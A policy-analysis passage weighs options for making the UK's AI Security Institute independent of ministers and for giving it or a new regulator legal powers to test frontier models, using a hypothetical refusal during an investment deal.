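AISI therefore qualifies for independence under the Cabinet Office's tests, but ministers would have to want to make it independent. In 2025 Starmer's government told departments to justify their existing arm's-length bodies or else close them, merge them or bring their work back into the department. Some of AISI's work also belongs close to ministers under any arrangement. Unlike measuring what a model can do, advising ministers on how to respond to an attack is part of governing.

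### The promise of 2024

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for companies, and the government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July, as Rough notes. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that soon after taking office, Kyle assured executives at Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and other companies that the AI bill would focus on large language models, and said it would turn AISI into an "arm's length government body". The bill would thus have both regulated companies and made the institute independent of ministers.

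The Tony Blair Institute consulted people from industry, universities and civil society for a paper it published in September 2024. It wanted AISI to have "operational freedom and limited political control" but no regulatory powers. The paper's model was the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health records. The guardian is legally independent of the health department and issues guidance, while another body enforces data protection law.

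The paper cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. An earlier government had meant to make the centre independent but never did, and the think tank thought this made it less effective. The centre later became a unit with a different name.

The content of the voluntary commitments also complicated Kyle's plan to turn them into law. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to assess their models' risks, say which risks would be intolerable, explain how they would stay within those limits and decide what to do if they could not. All four promises concern how a company manages its own risks. If the law had copied only these, AISI would still have had to ask companies for access, although later accounts of the bill included testing by governments. The think tank advised ministers not to copy any set of voluntary commitments straight into an Act.

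Ministers repeated the promise about AISI in January 2025 and then stopped talking about it. That July, a member of Parliament asked Kyle whether he planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied for the government that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This policy is sensible for software that screens job applicants, but it doesn't cover a model that could help someone attack a bank, because the danger exists before any regulated business has used the model.

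Narayan gave a broader reason for caution in February 2026, when he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the years ahead. He was right that tests written into an Act would soon be out of date. But the Tony Blair Institute had already suggested leaving thresholds, methods and terms of access to expert bodies that could revise them. Under that approach, an Act could set up such a body without specifying any tests.

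The Guardian reported in 2026 that work within government on compulsory testing had lapsed. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found that they had not done so by mid-October. Powers designed around illegal content would probably be a poor basis for demanding access to an unreleased model.

Narayan's letter to Byrne of 23 September included an article he had published in the Times, which he said set out the government's position on regulation. Two weeks later, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

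Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objected to Burnham's four principles of 30 November on the grounds that "Principles are not laws", and noted that the government still would not commit to legislation. The Prime Minister's Office did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It also promised an amendment that would only commit the government to reviewing whether its own services should come under the new rules. Neither the reporting duty nor the amendment would give AISI access to a model.

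On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary and the minister with the most direct interest in AI investment, rejected a law that would require companies to submit to tests. He warned in a BBC interview that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

### A refusal during an investment deal

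A hypothetical case shows how the proposals differ. A developer is in the last month of talks with Reynolds's department about a large data centre. AISI asks to test the developer's next model, which is due for release in three weeks, and the developer refuses.

Under the current arrangement, AISI's director would tell Cabinet Office officials that the company had refused access. The officials could press the company, but the business department would have a reason to ask them to wait until the company had signed. Ministers could then decline to comment on access, as their policy allows, and the public might never learn of the refusal. Making AISI an executive agency would change little, since ministers could still decide what its chief executive said.

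#### Naming companies that refuse

In 2024, the Commons science committee suggested the mildest remedy, after reports that AISI could not get access to some developers' models. It recommended that the next government name any developer that refused access and publish the developer's reasons, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*.

Naming companies that refuse testing needs no Act and could embarrass a company that advertises its commitment to safety. In the data centre case, however, the government would have to embarrass a company it was trying to attract. Naming would work better if AISI had a legal duty to publish every refusal, because ministers could then truthfully tell the company that they had no power to keep its refusal quiet. The company could still launch the model untested, but the public would know it had refused testing.

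#### Delaying a release

The peer who criticised the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June wanted AISI to be able to delay or prevent a release. That power would be useful when AISI has found a weakness and the company wants to launch anyway. In the data centre case, AISI has no model to test and so has no findings. The law would have to treat a company's refusal to hand over a model as grounds for delay, or companies could avoid the power by refusing.

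A power to delay a model's release would also require a standard for when to use it. AISI's evaluations are not pass/fail tests, so its staff would need to know how dangerous a model must be to justify keeping it off the market. If ministers could decide this separately for each model, a developer could raise the decision in investment talks with the government. A standard that Parliament had approved in advance would be harder to bargain over.

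#### Barring the sale of untested models

Chi Onwurah suggested barring companies from selling untested models. This would put more pressure on the developer in the data centre case, because it would lose British customers if it refused testing.

AISI can't test every model, so a simple ban on selling untested ones would keep harmless products off the market while they waited for its staff. To avoid this, the law could apply only to models above some level of capability and give AISI a deadline, after which the company could sell the model. A ban on sales also wouldn't cover models offered only in other countries, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was at first, or models that a company used only in its own laboratory.

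#### A duty on every developer

OpenAI also called for legislation in 2026. Its support makes it harder for ministers to argue that the industry would reject any law, though a company may support legislation in principle and still oppose a particular bill. A duty on all developers would end the disadvantage that cooperative ones face under a voluntary system. It could also suit large companies that can afford to comply, which is one reason the Tony Blair Institute wanted to exempt developers with few resources.

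In the data centre case, a common duty would protect ministers from a request for special treatment as long as the law didn't let them grant exemptions. Otherwise, an exemption could become part of the deal.

#### A regulator that relies on AISI

The most detailed of the 2026 proposals came from a committee of MPs, seven of whose eleven members were Labour. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which it published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Half of them concern work that AISI does or would support:

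- Nobody has a legal right of access to models.
- Nobody independent has to verify companies' safety claims.
- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
- They don't have to report incidents.
- Nobody has the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The other gaps are missing definitions of acceptable risk, weak controls on models that companies use internally, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee also found that people harmed by AI had inadequate means of redress and that whistleblowers had too little protection. It thought no single law would be enough and wanted targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

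Under this scheme, AISI would remain the technical expert and measure risk, and a new regulator would use its findings to take enforcement action. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

This division deals with most of the data centre case. The regulator could order the developer to hand over the model, and the officials negotiating the investment would have no authority over the regulator. They could no longer help the developer by tolerating its refusal. But none of the ten gaps concerns AISI's own independence from ministers. If AISI remained part of the Cabinet Office, officials who wanted to protect the investment could still ask it for a milder report, on which the regulator would base its decision.

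Like ministers, the committee linked safety to growth. It wrote that Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking that systems are safe. If AISI's tests became part of an export industry, ministers would have another commercial interest in the results. The committee could reduce this problem by adding legal protection for AISI to its scheme.

Byrne told Burnham that the four principles resembled the committee's and asked whether the companies would go along with them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham answered that people in the laboratories wanted governments to intervene. That doesn't settle the question, because a company can want intervention in general and still decide what each evaluator may publish. Departments normally reply to a committee's report within two months,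 which would mean by mid-January 2027.

### Whether AISI should be the regulator

While DSIT still existed, the campaign group ControlAI proposed making AISI an independent regulator under the department, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This would allow faster action, because the people who found a fault could order the company to fix it without first persuading another organisation.

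In the data centre case, AISI could demand the model and punish a refusal. But the word "independent" leaves open how much control ministers would have over it. A regulator under a department can have strong legal protection, or it can rely on a minister to set its budget and appoint its chair. DSIT was seeking investment from AI companies, so it would have been an awkward department to house their regulator.

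The case for a regulator is strong whether or not AISI becomes that regulator. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but can't make it do so, and therefore doesn't provide the protection that some people think it does. The proposed remedies range from better safeguards to blocking the construction of some models.

The Tony Blair Institute opposed giving AISI such powers because it thought companies would then trust AISI less. It also wrote in September 2024 that frontier systems posed limited risks and that a restrictive approach was not yet justified. AISI's later results on viruses and cyberattacks have made that judgement out of date, but the concern about trust remains.

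Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain. Such a body would deal with employers, software firms and public services as well as frontier developers. Giving the job to AISI would probably overwhelm its small research team with complaints about ordinary software. A separate regulator could use AISI's findings on frontier models and get its other evidence elsewhere.

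Separation also has a disadvantage, because the regulator would need enough specialists of its own to understand AISI's reports and notice when one was incomplete. It would compete for them with AISI and the companies, all of which recruit from the same small group of people.

### The objections

#### Slower hiring

A new public body needs a board, accounts, contracts and security arrangements before it can start most of its work. Ministers announced ARIA in February 2021, for example, but it did not formally begin until January 2023. AISI moved department in July 2026, and a second reorganisation could lead some of its staff to leave for better-paid jobs. Its recruitment exceptions come from the Civil Service Commission and might not carry over to a new body.

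AISI might not need the exceptions, however. Many arm's-length bodies employ people who are not civil servants, and the legal requirement for open competition that AISI had to get round would not apply to them. The Treasury could still limit pay. AISI could also continue as a directorate until the new body was ready, and the Act could transfer its staff on their existing terms. The objection therefore mainly concerns the year or two of transition, which is a serious drawback while models are improving so quickly.

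Parliament could avoid much of the disruption of creating a new organisation by giving legal protection only to AISI's director. The National Data Guardian is a single office-holder with a small staff. An Act could similarly give AISI's director a fixed term and a right to publish, and leave everyone else in the civil service. The department would still control the staff and computers, though, and AISI needs far more of both than the guardian does.

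#### Distance from ministers

AISI's directors could warn Burnham by letter on 29 November and see him act on it the next day. An outside body might wait longer for his attention or struggle to get secret intelligence.

The OBR shows that independence needn't have this effect. Its staff have to assess the chancellor's plans, so they see them before Parliament does, and they have a legal right to government information. An Act could give AISI the same right and require it to warn ministers of an urgent danger.

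The OBR's experience also shows the risk of making a small organisation protect its own secrets. In November 2025 the OBR accidentally made its Budget forecast available online before the chancellor gave her speech, and its chair resigned. AISI's secrets include ways round the safeguards of models that millions of people use. The government could reduce the risk by letting an independent AISI keep using the Cabinet Office's secure systems, although AISI would then depend on its former department for a vital service.

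#### Less candour from companies

The best argument against giving AISI enforcement powers is that companies might be less open with a tester that could punish them. But engineers would be just as guarded if AISI passed everything they said to a separate regulator.

The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which is part of the transport department, offers a partial model. It has legal powers to obtain evidence but does not assign blame or punish airlines, and the law protects witnesses' statements from most uses outside the investigation. AISI could similarly have a right of access to the model and a duty to give the regulator its test results, while its informal conversations with engineers stayed confidential. It would be hard to decide what should stay confidential when an engineer revealed a danger that the tests had missed. In that case AISI should have to tell the regulator, even if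 that made other engineers more guarded.

#### Loss of access to foreign models

Reynolds's objection is more serious, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. A developer that thought British testing too slow might launch elsewhere first, and British firms would then wait longer for tools that their competitors already had. Apple and Meta did something similar in 2024, when both delayed AI features in the European Union and blamed its regulations.

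How likely companies are to abandon British customers depends on what the law requires. Few would leave over a two-week test that they already allow voluntarily, but more might do so over an open-ended power to demand changes. The business committee recognised that most of the leading developers were outside Britain's legal reach, so it wanted an international convention as well as domestic law. Reynolds has a good argument for a short, predictable test and for working with other governments, but a weaker one for having no legal duty at all.

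### A law about the institute alone

Parliament could still pass a law to protect AISI from ministers. The law would impose no requirements on companies, so it could not cause Britain to lose access to foreign technology. It would also fulfil the government's January 2025 promise to make AISI a statutory body.

A short Act could require a committee of MPs to agree before ministers appointed or removed AISI's leaders, as the Treasury Committee must for the OBR's. It could also give AISI a budget that Parliament voted on separately. AISI would have to publish its main findings and a list of the models it had asked for, showing whether it received each one. AISI could withhold details on security grounds, and a reviewer with clearance could check that it did so honestly.

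Ministers would still have a legitimate interest in AISI's priorities, because they are responsible for national security and answer to voters. The chancellor already sends the Bank of England a public letter that sets its inflation target but leaves interest rates to the bank. The minister for AI could send AISI a similar letter. If it left out bias or loss of control, MPs could ask why. AISI could still study the omitted subject if its duties in the Act covered it.

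In the data centre case, AISI would announce the refusal whether or not the talks had finished. Reynolds could not ask AISI to wait, and the company would know that before it refused. That might persuade the company to agree to tests, particularly if its competitors all had. If the company still refused, it would launch its model on schedule, and AISI would have to buy access like any other customer.
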